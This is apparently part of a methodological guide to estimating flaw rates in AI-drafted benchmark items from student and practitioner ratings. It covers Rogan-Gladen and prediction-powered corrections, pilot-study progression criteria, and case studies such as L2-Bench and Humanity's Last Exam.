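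The explanations were persuasive partly because they cited real warning signs. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. This is a real sign of melanoma, so a lay reader had no reason to object. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, an older model, and acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

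For a developer who wants to find flawed items, the relevant figure is the 21.1-point loss the study found when raters got bad help, not the overall gain of 7.7 points. If the model that drafted an item also explains it to the rater, the explanation is likely to support any mistakes in it, so raters get bad help on the flawed items. A different model would be safer, although it may make some of the same errors. An assistant also makes raters less independent. If 25 students consult the same one and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to 0.5, they become equivalent to about two independent raters instead of about seven.

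The study also included 153 primary care doctors, whose accuracy hardly changed when the AI system was wrong. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because their accuracy had little room to fall. They had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is fairer. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI system was right, and more of the students than of the doctors fell into this group. However, someone who ignored the system but could not diagnose the images it got wrong would also count as deferential, so the measure does not separate trust from ignorance. Among the lay people, those classed as deferential had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

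AI help can still be valuable for people with partial training. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI help raised non-dermatology trainees' diagnostic accuracy from 30.7% to 54.7%. This average is useful to a clinic that wants more correct diagnoses, but it does not show how many of the system's errors the trainees caught.

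Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests asking people for their own diagnosis before they see the system's. In the study, doctors who saw a language model's explanation first deferred 19 percentage points more often, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. For a benchmark developer, the main advantage of asking first is that it preserves a rating the AI system has not influenced. The developer can record the student's first verdict, show the AI system's comments, and then record any change and the reason for it. If a student withdraws an objection after reading the comments, an expert should still review the original objection.

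## Correcting non-expert ratings with a small expert sample

Training and better rubrics may reduce students' mistakes, but neither shows how many remain. A developer can estimate the number from a double-rated sample, in which practitioners rate a random selection of the students' items without seeing the students' ratings. The developer can then use a few dozen practitioner ratings to correct hundreds of student ratings, although the result is often less precise than it looks.

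The sample must include items that the students passed. Suppose, in an invented example, that students flag 40 of 400 items as flawed. The developer sends only those 40 to practitioners, who confirm that 23 are flawed. This shows how often a flag is right, but any of the following could be true of the other 360 items:

| Flawed items among the 360 passed | Flawed items in total | Share of flaws the students caught |
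|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 100% |
| 34 | 57 | 40% |
| 177 | 200 | 12% |

The practitioners' 40 verdicts fit all three rows equally well. Only a check of passed items can tell them apart.

### Estimating how many items are flawed

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction uses sensitivity, which here is the share of flawed items that the students flag, and specificity, the share of sound items that they pass.

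Let f be the share of all items that the students flag and r the true share of flawed items. The flags include flawed items that the students caught and sound items that they flagged by mistake:

f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, f is 0.10. Suppose a double-rated sample shows a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. Then

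r = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.35 = 14.3%

This is about 57 of the 400 items, divided as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 23 | 34 | 57 |
| Sound | 17 | 326 | 343 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The correction estimates that 34 of the 360 passed items are flawed, but it does not identify them. A passed item still has a 9.5% chance of being flawed, compared with 57% for a flagged one.

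The correction fails if students flag flawed and sound items at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and the flags contain no information about which items are flawed.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The 14.3% depends on the students' sensitivity, which the developer usually has to estimate from very few flawed items. Suppose practitioners rate 70 random items and find 10 flawed and 60 sound. The students had flagged 4 of the 10 and 3 of the 60, which gives a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. The table shows how the 14.3% would change if the students had flagged one or two more, or one or two fewer, of the 10 flawed items.

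| Flawed items caught, out of 10 | Sensitivity | Estimated flaw rate | Estimated flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 33.3% | 133 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 20.0% | 80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 14.3% | 57 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 11.1% | 44 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 9.1% | 36 |

A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 runs from about 0.17 to 0.69, so every row is plausible. Small changes in specificity also matter: if the students had flagged 7 of the 60 sound items instead of 3, the estimated flaw rate would be about −6%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the correction often gives negative rates. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible value means the two error rates do not fit the observed share of flags. A developer who rounds the value up to zero would hide this mismatch.

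Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/k] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of items the students rated, and m and k are the numbers of flawed and sound items used to estimate the two error rates. In the example, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points if Se and Sp were known exactly. With only 10 flawed and 60 sound items to estimate them, it is about 10 points, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about a third of all items. Izbicki and colleagues criticise studies that treat the error rates as known, because this makes the result look much more certain than it is.

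A real case shows the same problem. Edwards and colleagues used data from 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

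### When the practitioners' own ratings are more precise

In the invented example, practitioners found 10 flawed items in a random sample of 70. This gives an estimate of 14.3% without the students' ratings, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses more data but is less precise, because dividing by 0.35 magnifies every error in the numerator.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the correction beats using the same number of expert ratings alone. At a flaw rate of 14.3%, a rater with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.91 on both to meet their condition. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

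A better method is to estimate the flaw rate separately for flagged and passed items. In the sample, practitioners found flaws in 4 of the 7 flagged items and 6 of the 63 passed ones. Applied to the full set, these rates give

40 × 4/7 + 360 × 6/63 = 23 + 34 = 57

The total is the same as before because the sample happens to contain the same share of flagged items as the full set, but the standard error is about 3.8 points, slightly lower than the 4.2 points from the practitioners' ratings alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this is the most precise approach when the double-rated sample is random and large.

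The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the flaw rate changes. If the developer improves the prompts and generates a second batch with half as many flaws, a flag will be wrong more often, even if the students recognise flawed and sound items as well as before. The separate rates for flagged and passed items no longer apply, but sensitivity and specificity may still apply. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased when the double-rated sample had a different flaw rate from the items under evaluation.

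A developer can also plant errors in sound items and count how many the students catch, which gives a firmer estimate of sensitivity than 10 natural flaws. The planted errors have to be as hard to notice as natural ones, or the students will seem better at catching errors than they are. For small expert samples, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another option, estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together under constraints.

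### When practitioners find no flaws

Suppose practitioners check 60 random items from the 360 that students passed and find no flaws. If 5% of the passed items were flawed, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A flaw rate above about 5% is therefore unlikely, but a rate of 3% or 4% is still quite possible.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If a random sample of n items contains no flaws, the 95% upper limit on the flaw rate is about 3/n. For 60 items this is 5%, so as many as 18 of the 360 passed items could be flawed. To lower the limit to 1%, practitioners would have to check 300 items from a very large set, or about 200 from a set of 360.

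A developer with a fixed number of practitioner ratings also has to decide how to divide them between flagged and passed items. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, recommends Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which gives more ratings to groups that are large or hard to predict. In the invented example, the rule assigns about 11 of 70 ratings to flagged items and 59 to passed ones. Flagged items are harder to predict, but there are nine times as many passed items. The developer then has to weight the two results by group size, 40 and 360.

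This division is best for estimating the flaw rate. A developer who also wants to repair the benchmark should have practitioners check all 40 flagged items, since more than half are probably flawed.

### Correcting an average rating

Ratings on a five-point scale need a different correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for combining many predictions from a machine-learning system with a few trusted measurements. The method works the same way with many cheap ratings from students and a few trusted ratings from practitioners.

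In another invented example, students give 400 rubrics an average of 4.2 out of 5. On a random sample of 50, the students' average is 4.1 and the practitioners' is 3.7. The students rated the sample 0.4 points higher than the practitioners did, so the developer subtracts 0.4 from the students' overall average:

corrected mean = 4.2 − (4.1 − 3.7) = 3.8

The result is higher than the practitioners' 3.7 because the students rated the sample slightly lower than the full set. This suggests that the sample's rubrics were slightly weaker than average, and the correction adjusts for that.

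The 95% interval is approximately

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(d²/n + s²/N)

where d is the standard deviation of the differences between student and practitioner ratings, s is the standard deviation of the student ratings, and n and N are the numbers of double-rated and student-rated items. If the students rated every item the developer wants to describe, their overall average has no sampling error, and the second term drops out. With n = 50 and d = 0.8, the interval is then about 3.6 to 4.0.

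If the sample is random, the corrected mean is unbiased no matter how poor the students' ratings are. A student who rated at random would add the same expected amount to both student averages, which would cancel out, but the estimate would be less precise.

Survey researchers have used this idea for decades. They call it double sampling, and it combines a cheap measurement of many people with an expensive one of a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this history, and Mozer shows that their formula for a mean is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. Mozer argues that users of the newer method should also adopt survey researchers' checks, such as whether the cheap ratings have the same distribution in the expert-rated sample as in the full set. In the example, a developer could compare the shares of 3s, 4s and 5s that the students gave in each.

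### How much practitioner time the student ratings save

The saving depends on how strongly the two groups' ratings correlate. If students and practitioners largely agree on which rubrics are better, the differences between their ratings vary little and the correction is precise. If they do not, subtracting the students' ratings adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight, w:

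corrected mean = practitioners' mean + w × (students' mean on all items − students' mean on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the 3.8 above, and a weight of 0 ignores the students and gives 3.7. With a very large number of student ratings, the variance of the result is

(σp² − 2wρσpσs + w²σs²) / n

where σp and σs are the standard deviations of the practitioners' and students' ratings and ρ is the correlation between them. This is smallest when w = ρσp/σs, and it then equals σp²(1 − ρ²)/n. The n double-rated items are therefore worth n/(1 − ρ²) items that practitioners rate without any help from students. The table shows this for 50 double-rated items, assuming that both groups' ratings have the same spread.

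| Correlation | Worth with w = 1 | Worth with the best w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 263 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight saves only five practitioner ratings, and the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the students' ratings. At 0.7, the students' ratings nearly double the value of the sample. The highest average correlation between students' and teachers' marks in the meta-analyses of peer assessment, 0.69, would make 50 items as informative as about 95. The correlation of 0.44 between lay people's and therapists' ratings of GPT-3's reflections would make them as informative as about 62. Disagreement among practitioners also limits the saving, because students cannot predict the part of a practitioner's rating that another practitioner would not share.

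The best weight has to be estimated, and estimating it from a small sample adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed ratings, the weighted correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.14 for 50 double-rated items and 0.24 for 20. Five-point ratings are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a guide. Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow when the same items determine both the weight and the corrected mean. Splitting the sample in two avoids this but raises the threshold for 50 items to about 0.21. According to *On the use of historical estimates* (2020), survey statisticians knew of a similar weakness in double sampling by 1978.

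A developer can use the same formula to plan how many practitioner ratings to collect. If practitioners' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, estimating their average to within 0.2 points takes about 78 items without student ratings. With student ratings, it takes about 71 items if the correlation between student and practitioner ratings is 0.3, and 40 if it is 0.7. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for such calculations. It warns that researchers who count cheap labels as expert labels will plan studies that are too small.

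Student ratings also cost money or time, unless the developer already has them from a pilot. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for deciding whether cheap ratings are worth collecting. The developer first calculates the average squared difference between cheap and expert ratings, then divides it by the variance of the expert ratings. The cheap ratings are not worth collecting if the result exceeds

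expert cost / (expert cost + cheap cost)

Student ratings are worth collecting only if their mean squared difference from practitioners' ratings, divided by the variance of practitioners' ratings, is below a limit set by the relative cost of the two. If a practitioner's rating costs five times as much as a student's, the limit is 5/6, or 0.83. Suppose both groups' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 and students rate 0.4 points too high on average. If the correlation between the two groups' ratings is 0.7, the ratio is 0.80, so student ratings are only just worth collecting. If the correlation is 0.3, the ratio is 1.60, and the developer should spend the whole budget on practitioners.

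Ratings from a language model cost far less, so they can be worth using even if they are less accurate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) similarly argues that predicted survey answers of modest accuracy can improve an estimate if they are cheap and plentiful and real answers are expensive. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the weighted correction with automatic metrics as the cheap ratings.

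### Assumptions behind the corrections

All of these methods, except the one that uses planted errors, require the double-rated sample to be random. If practitioners choose which items to rate, they may prefer short ones or familiar topics, where students may also make fewer mistakes. A developer can still match practitioners to topics they know, as in the L2-Bench study, by first selecting items at random and then finding a suitable practitioner for each. The sample would no longer be random if practitioners then skipped the difficult items.

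The corrections also treat the practitioners' verdicts as correct. If practitioners overlook an error that a student notices, the calculation counts the student's flag as a false alarm and lowers the estimate of the students' specificity. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Since practitioners often disagree about benchmark items, a developer should have at least two of them rate each item in the sample and decide beforehand how to combine their verdicts.

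Error rates from one set of items may not apply to another. Suppose a newer model drafts a second set of 400 items whose flaws are harder to notice, so the students' sensitivity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while their specificity stays at 0.95. If 20% of the new items are flawed, the students will flag 8% of them. A developer who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.40 will estimate the flaw rate as (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/0.35, or 8.6%, and wrongly conclude that the new items are better than the old ones, which had a flaw rate of 14.3%.

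Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Fiedler had LLM judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For one judge in biology, this value was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5. Applying the same judge error rates to both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

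This affects L2-Bench too, where an LLM judge supplies the cheap ratings. Edgell and colleagues report confidence intervals of about ±0.7 points for the leading systems, but these reflect only variation between tasks. They acknowledge that judge errors could account for the 1.4-point gap between the top two systems, and plan to include such errors in later intervals. The practitioners' verdicts would help with this, but they cover only the reference answers and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the nine ranked systems. The judge's error rates may differ for those nine.

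Differences between topics cause a similar problem within one benchmark. Suppose half of the 400 rubrics concern lesson planning and half concern feedback, and practitioners would rate both halves 3.8 on average. Students also average 3.8 on the lesson-planning rubrics but 4.6 on the feedback rubrics. Subtracting the overall difference of 0.4 gives the correct average for the whole set, but it gives 3.4 for lesson planning and 4.2 for feedback. Mozer shows that a larger double-rated sample does not reduce this kind of error. The developer has to correct each topic separately and needs enough practitioner ratings in each topic to do so. For L2-Bench's 12 competencies, a sample of 50 would provide only about four items per competency. If the differences between student and practitioner ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, each competency's average would be uncertain by at least 0.8 points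 either way.

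## How to read a pilot and plan the practitioner study

The correction methods need practitioner ratings, which a developer who has just finished a student pilot usually lacks. The developer still has to prepare the materials, the rating form and the timetable before recruiting practitioners. A pilot is a good basis for this preparation, but a poor one for any decision that depends on knowing the field.

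### Decisions a student pilot can support

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Rewrite a task or criterion | Raters explain it in different ways or point to a phrase they could not follow |
| Change the rating form | Raters make entry mistakes or work outside the form |
| Budget time for each item | Recorded times from opening an item to submitting the rating |
| Recruit spare raters | The share of raters who dropped out, and when |
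| Look for specialists in a topic | Raters skip the topic or say they cannot judge it |
| Repair or drop an item | A fault that anyone can confirm, such as a missing attachment |

In the L2-Bench pilot, teams could enter ratings on an annotation platform or in a spreadsheet, and they preferred the spreadsheet. Edgell and colleagues list the platform's poor user experience among the reasons for missing ratings. For the practitioner study, the developers built their own web application.

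Students' times and drop-out rates may not apply to practitioners. In L2-Bench, 19% of the students dropped out, compared with 34% of the practitioners. The students had teammates and the chance of a prize, while the practitioners worked alone online. The developers also expected practitioners to work faster than students, partly because of their expertise. That is plausible, but a pilot without practitioners could not test it. Experts may instead take longer because they notice more problems.

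### Why a pilot cannot settle questions of quality

Medical researchers have debated the proper use of pilots for decades. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, to pilots. It defines a feasibility study as research into whether a larger study can and should go ahead, and how. A pilot is a feasibility study in which researchers carry out all or part of the larger study on a smaller scale. The extension covers randomised trials, but Eldridge and colleagues expect much of it to suit other pilots.

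Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011), in *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research*, argue that a pilot should not test whether a treatment works, because small samples give very imprecise results. The approximate 95% interval for the difference between two equal groups is

d ± 4/√N

where d is the observed difference in standard deviations and N is the total number of participants. With 18 people in each group and a difference of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.17 to 1.17. The treatment could be slightly harmful or extremely effective. A researcher who used this interval to plan the main trial would need anywhere from 12 to 576 people per group. If the pilot happens to exaggerate the effect, the main trial will be too small to detect it. If the pilot underestimates the effect, the researcher may abandon a good treatment.

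The same calculation applies to a comparison of AI systems. Suppose students rate 18 lesson plans from each of two systems and favour System A by half a standard deviation. Students could still prefer System B overall. Rating more plans would narrow the interval, but the result would still describe only students' preferences. Leon and colleagues similarly point out that a pilot's findings may not extend to kinds of patients it did not include.

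Practitioners also have to judge correctness and realism, since students can approve a wrong answer or believe in a scenario that never occurs. They are needed to set the pass mark too, the score at which a system counts as good enough for some use. Suppose students find most answers above 70% acceptable and the developer sets the pass mark there. If the rubric has no criterion for a certain teaching error, answers with that error can pass, and the students would probably not have noticed it. To set a defensible mark, practitioners would have to read answers that score just above and just below a proposed mark and say which ones they would use with a class.

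### Setting stop, amend and go rules beforehand

The checklist by Eldridge and colleagues has an item for any criteria researchers set in advance for deciding whether, or how, to proceed to the main study. Without such criteria, a developer can describe almost any result as encouraging. Researchers often use a traffic-light system in which green means go, amber means amend and red means stop. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* suggests that this system may work better than a choice between stopping and going ahead.

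*Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* shows how the system works in practice. The researchers wanted more than 40% of screened patients to be eligible and found 39%, which was amber. Only 11% of eligible patients accepted random assignment, and anything below 20% was red. The researchers could not assess whether caregivers kept up the programme at home, because too few returned their logs.

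A developer could set similar rules for a rating pilot. The thresholds below are invented, and the last column applies them to the L2-Bench pilot for illustration.

| Measure | Go | Amend | Stop | L2-Bench pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who finish | 80% or more | 60–79% | Below 60% | 81% |
| Planned ratings completed | 70% or more | 40–69% | Below 40% | 43% |
| Items with three or more ratings | 90% or more | 70–89% | Below 70% | 77% |
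| Planted teaching errors that raters catch | 70% or more | 30–69% | Below 30% | Not measured |

Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, advise researchers to justify each threshold but treat it as a guideline. A small pilot can miss a target by chance, as the 39% result may have done. They also suggest treating a red result as a major problem that needs urgent attention and may not have a solution. In the table, a red result for planted teaching errors would be a reason to stop using students' ratings as evidence about teaching, but the rest of the project would continue.

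Researchers can judge a pilot by all its measures together or by the worst one alone. Weighing them together makes sense when one result can make up for another. For example, a developer who is short of ratings but has kept most of the raters can extend the deadline. But good retention cannot make up for raters who miss nearly every teaching error, so researchers should decide whether students' approval counts as evidence about teaching solely by how many teaching errors the raters catch.

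Mellor and colleagues also recommend checking progress against the criteria during the pilot and recording any problems and attempted solutions. Their advice draws on reviews of published trials and funding applications, interviews, a survey and workshops. They acknowledge that this advice, which represents experienced researchers' judgement, needs further evaluation.

### Four common results and how to read them

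A pilot can produce high average scores but low agreement between raters, as L2-Bench did. Because the student raters did not agree on which items were weaker, the developer should not use the item scores to decide which items to revise or to exempt high-scoring items from review. Practitioners should receive a random sample that includes some items the students rated highly.

If raters skipped many items, they may have run out of time, disliked the form or felt unable to judge. When a trial recruits too slowly, *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* recommends checking whether too few people were approached, were eligible or agreed to take part. A developer can similarly use the platform's logs to look for the cause of skipped items. Unopened items suggest a lack of time, and items abandoned after ten minutes suggest difficulty. If raters work through the items in random order,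 a lack of time should affect all topics about equally, so a topic with far more skips than the others probably has some other problem.

Students can usually tell when they do not understand something, so it is reassuring if they make few complaints about wording. But if they make few complaints about teaching methods, that is weak evidence that the methods are good, unless the developer has shown that these students can recognise a bad one.

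A developer can act soonest on specific objections. If a student writes that a 45-minute lesson plan contains 60 minutes of activities, anyone can check this by adding up the times. But the developer should pass a comment that an activity is too hard for beginners to a practitioner before changing anything.

### Cheap additions that make a pilot more informative

The most useful addition is a set of planted flaws. A practitioner takes sound items and introduces realistic errors, and a second practitioner confirms that the originals were sound and the changes are real flaws. Suppose the developer mixes the altered items with the rest and gets these results:

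| Kind of flaw | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing instructions | 10 | 9 |
| Rubric contradicts the reference answer | 10 | 7 |
| Teaching error | 10 | 2 |

The overall rate of 60% would be misleading, because it combines flaws that students nearly always notice with flaws they usually miss. Ten flaws of each kind are enough to show a large difference but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 10 runs from about 3% to 56%.

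At 10 to 20 minutes per item, three ratings of each altered item would take 15 to 30 hours in total. Altered items should be a small share of the set, or raters may start looking for flaws and do better than usual. The developer should tell raters beforehand that some items contain deliberate errors, and must remove those items before releasing the benchmark.

The developer could also add a "cannot judge" option next to the five-point scale. Without it, a student who does not know enough to rate an item has to guess or skip it, and the developer cannot tell a guess from a judgement. Topics that students often mark "cannot judge" should go to practitioners first. Some students who lack the necessary knowledge will still give a rating, because people who judge an answer by its fluency may feel able to rate it.

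Raters should also give reasons, including for some of their high ratings. A student who gives a rubric a 5 because "it covers everything in the reference answer" has checked that the two match, which is useful but isn't evidence that either is right. Writing a reason for every rating would slow the work considerably, so a developer could require one for each low rating and for a random tenth of the high ones.

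Finally, a few practitioners can rate some of the same items. Three practitioners rating 20 random items at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours in total. Twenty items are too few for a precise correction, but if the practitioners find serious errors in five items that every student passed, the developer knows not to rely on the students' approval.

### Wording the claims

*Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* lists common faults in pilot reports, including too much emphasis on testing hypotheses and no clear feasibility objectives. The L2-Bench pilot had suitable objectives, to collect early feedback and to prepare for the practitioner study, but some of the developers' conclusions went further than their evidence. The table gives suggested alternatives to three published phrases, the first two from the pilot paper and the third from the paper on the finished benchmark.

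| Published wording | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "tasks were validated as authentic" | Students, most of whom had never taught, generally found the tasks believable (4.24 out of 5). |
| "promising early signal that the L2-Bench construct is sound" | Students gave the criteria an average of 3.93 out of 5 but did not agree on which were adequate. Practitioners have not yet rated them. |
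| "expert-reviewed and fully validated task-response pairs" | Experts reviewed all the items. Practitioners rated 474 of them, and about 300 received three or more ratings. |

Ariel and Laban (2026) are more careful in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* about what their crowd raters can show. Their benchmark tests whether AI systems give practical help or only sympathy. In one example, a person who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. Raters ignore the purely supportive sentences in the reply and judge whether the rest is a complete answer.

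Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models, then recruited two people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to score 191 of the replies. The chance-corrected agreement between these raters and Ariel and Laban was 0.82 on how far sympathy had displaced practical help. They present this as a test of whether people who did not build the rubric can apply it, and add that a good score does not establish that the advice is correct or safe. A lay rater can see that a reply tells the person to claim unemployment benefit today, but may not know whether its account of the rules is accurate. Ariel and Laban also put little weight on their close agreement with each other, since they developed the rubric together.

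One of their claims is weaker. They report that the outside raters ranked four groups of models in the same order as the authors did, apart from one tie. This comparison used only the 96 sampled replies to scenarios designed to invite the fault. On those replies, the authors' own scores ranked the mid-tier models worst, with a failure rate of 46.7%. Across all replies to such scenarios, they were second best, at 8.8%. The sample could show whether the two sets of raters agreed on the same replies, but it was not reliable evidence of which models were better.

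### Designing the practitioner study

Practitioners should rate topics they know. L2-Bench matched people to competencies, but fairly loosely. Assessment specialists received at most three of the 12 competencies, which saved their time for items few others could judge, while everyone else could receive up to eight. A stricter study could ask practitioners when they last did the task, since someone who trained as an examiner 15 years ago may not know current practice.

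The developer should hide the pilot scores, because a practitioner who sees that students gave a rubric 4.6 may look less hard for faults. Hiding the rubric at first can also help, because a practitioner who has already listed what a good lesson plan needs is more likely to notice what a model-drafted rubric leaves out. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics for a subset of questions and graded the answers before they saw any automated rubric or score. Starting without the rubric takes longer than rating a finished one, so it may be practical only for a sample of items.

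Practitioners should also rate a random set of pilot items in their original form, to separate the effect of revising the items from the effect of changing the raters. L2-Bench made both changes at once. Students gave the original criteria 3.93, and practitioners gave the revised ones 4.18. The table shows how to interpret three averages that practitioners might have given the original criteria.

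| Practitioners' average for the original criteria | Effect of the revision | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3.70 | Up 0.48 | Practitioners stricter by 0.23 |
| 3.93 | Up 0.25 | None |
| 4.18 | None | Practitioners more generous by 0.25 |

Each practitioner should see only one version of an item, because seeing one could influence their opinion of the other. The developer should report the students' ratings separately. Leon and colleagues advise against combining pilot data with data from the main study, because researchers usually change their methods between the two.

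To decide how many ratings to collect, the developer can start from the smallest difference that would change a decision. Leon and colleagues' rule of thumb is that 16/d² ratings per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Suppose a gap of 0.3 points between two topics would change which rubrics the developer revises first. If practitioners' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.71, as they did for L2-Bench's criteria, d is 0.42 and each topic needs about 90 ratings. The number is higher if a few people supply many of the ratings.

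Some researchers use pilots to plan sample sizes. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* repeats a 2004 review's list of seven objectives for pilots, one of which is to get initial estimates for the sample size calculation. A pilot can give a rough idea of how much ratings vary, but the difference the main study is designed to detect should be based on what matters in practice.

The order in which the platform releases items also matters. The practitioners gave enough ratings in total for every L2-Bench item to have three, but 40% of the items got fewer. Edgell and colleagues now recommend releasing items in batches, each only after the items in the previous batch have reached the target number of ratings.

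Of the 221 practitioners, 35 worked for the organisation running the study. They rated the tasks' authenticity lower on average (4.28) than practitioners from external networks did (4.52), so there is no sign that they favoured the benchmark. A developer should still report staff and external ratings separately, as this study did.

### Targets that the study could miss

Edgell and colleagues based their targets for practitioners' average ratings on the pilot, where students' ratings had already met them. The practitioners' ratings met them too, which showed that practitioners were not much harsher than students. It did not show that the items were good enough, because nobody had established what average a good benchmark needs. If practitioners gave a fifth of the tasks a 2 and the rest an average of 4.5, the overall average would still meet the authenticity target of 4.0. A target for the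 share of items that practitioners would use without changes would be harder to meet by accident.

The developers set a better target for the reference answers, which was that practitioners would prefer them about 70% of the time. No pilot result had suggested this, so the study could miss the target, and it clearly did. Their target for the LLM judge was less clear because the pilot paper gives the required agreement with practitioners as 0.60 in a table and 0.20 in the text. The judge exceeded both, but if agreement had been 0.40, the developers could have claimed either success or failure.

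Under the plan for excluding items, an item would go to the development team for review if its average rating for authenticity or criteria fell below 2.5, if its ratings were very widely spread, if every rater preferred the AI answer, or if at least two raters described a serious problem. The team would then decide whether to keep, revise or exclude it.

The threshold of 2.5 is very low. If three practitioners rate a rubric 2, 2 and 4, it passes with an average of 2.67, even though two of them disagree that it can be used to distinguish good answers from bad. Few items are likely to fall below the threshold, because it is about 1.7 points below the practitioners' overall average for criteria, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.71.

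Requiring comments from two raters has a similar effect. If each of three practitioners has a 40% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but at least two will do so only 35% of the time. The rule about preferences has the opposite problem. If five raters each choose the AI answer 30% of the time, as the developers expected, all five would choose it by chance for about 0.2% of items. With three raters and the nearly even split the developers found, all three would choose it by chance for about 12%.

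The rules only trigger a review, so a false alarm takes some of an expert's time but does not remove an item. The developers' wish to avoid excluding too many items therefore does not justify such strict conditions. A developer could review every item with an average below 3.5 or a single specific objection, and be strict at the second stage instead. At least one reviewer should come from outside the development team, whose members may find it hard to see faults in items they have already approved.

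### Practitioners make mistakes too

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions written mostly by academic specialists, shows how many errors can survive expert review. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. It noted that the benchmark's reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. The benchmark's developers later commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Neither figure is an exact error rate, since a published paper or a reviewer can also be wrong, but even 18% is high for questions that had passed expert review.

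A smaller example is L2-Bench's criterion for responding in real time, which does not suit written replies. Experts agreed on the shared criteria, and the published list still includes this one, explained as "not too delayed".

A developer can reduce such errors by giving practitioners enough time to check sources and having a second practitioner answer the question before seeing the answer key. Some errors will still reach the released benchmark, so users need a way to report them. L2-Bench's developers planned numbered releases and an archive of excluded items with the reason for each exclusion. If they also rescore the systems after each correction, users can see whether the errors affected the ranking.
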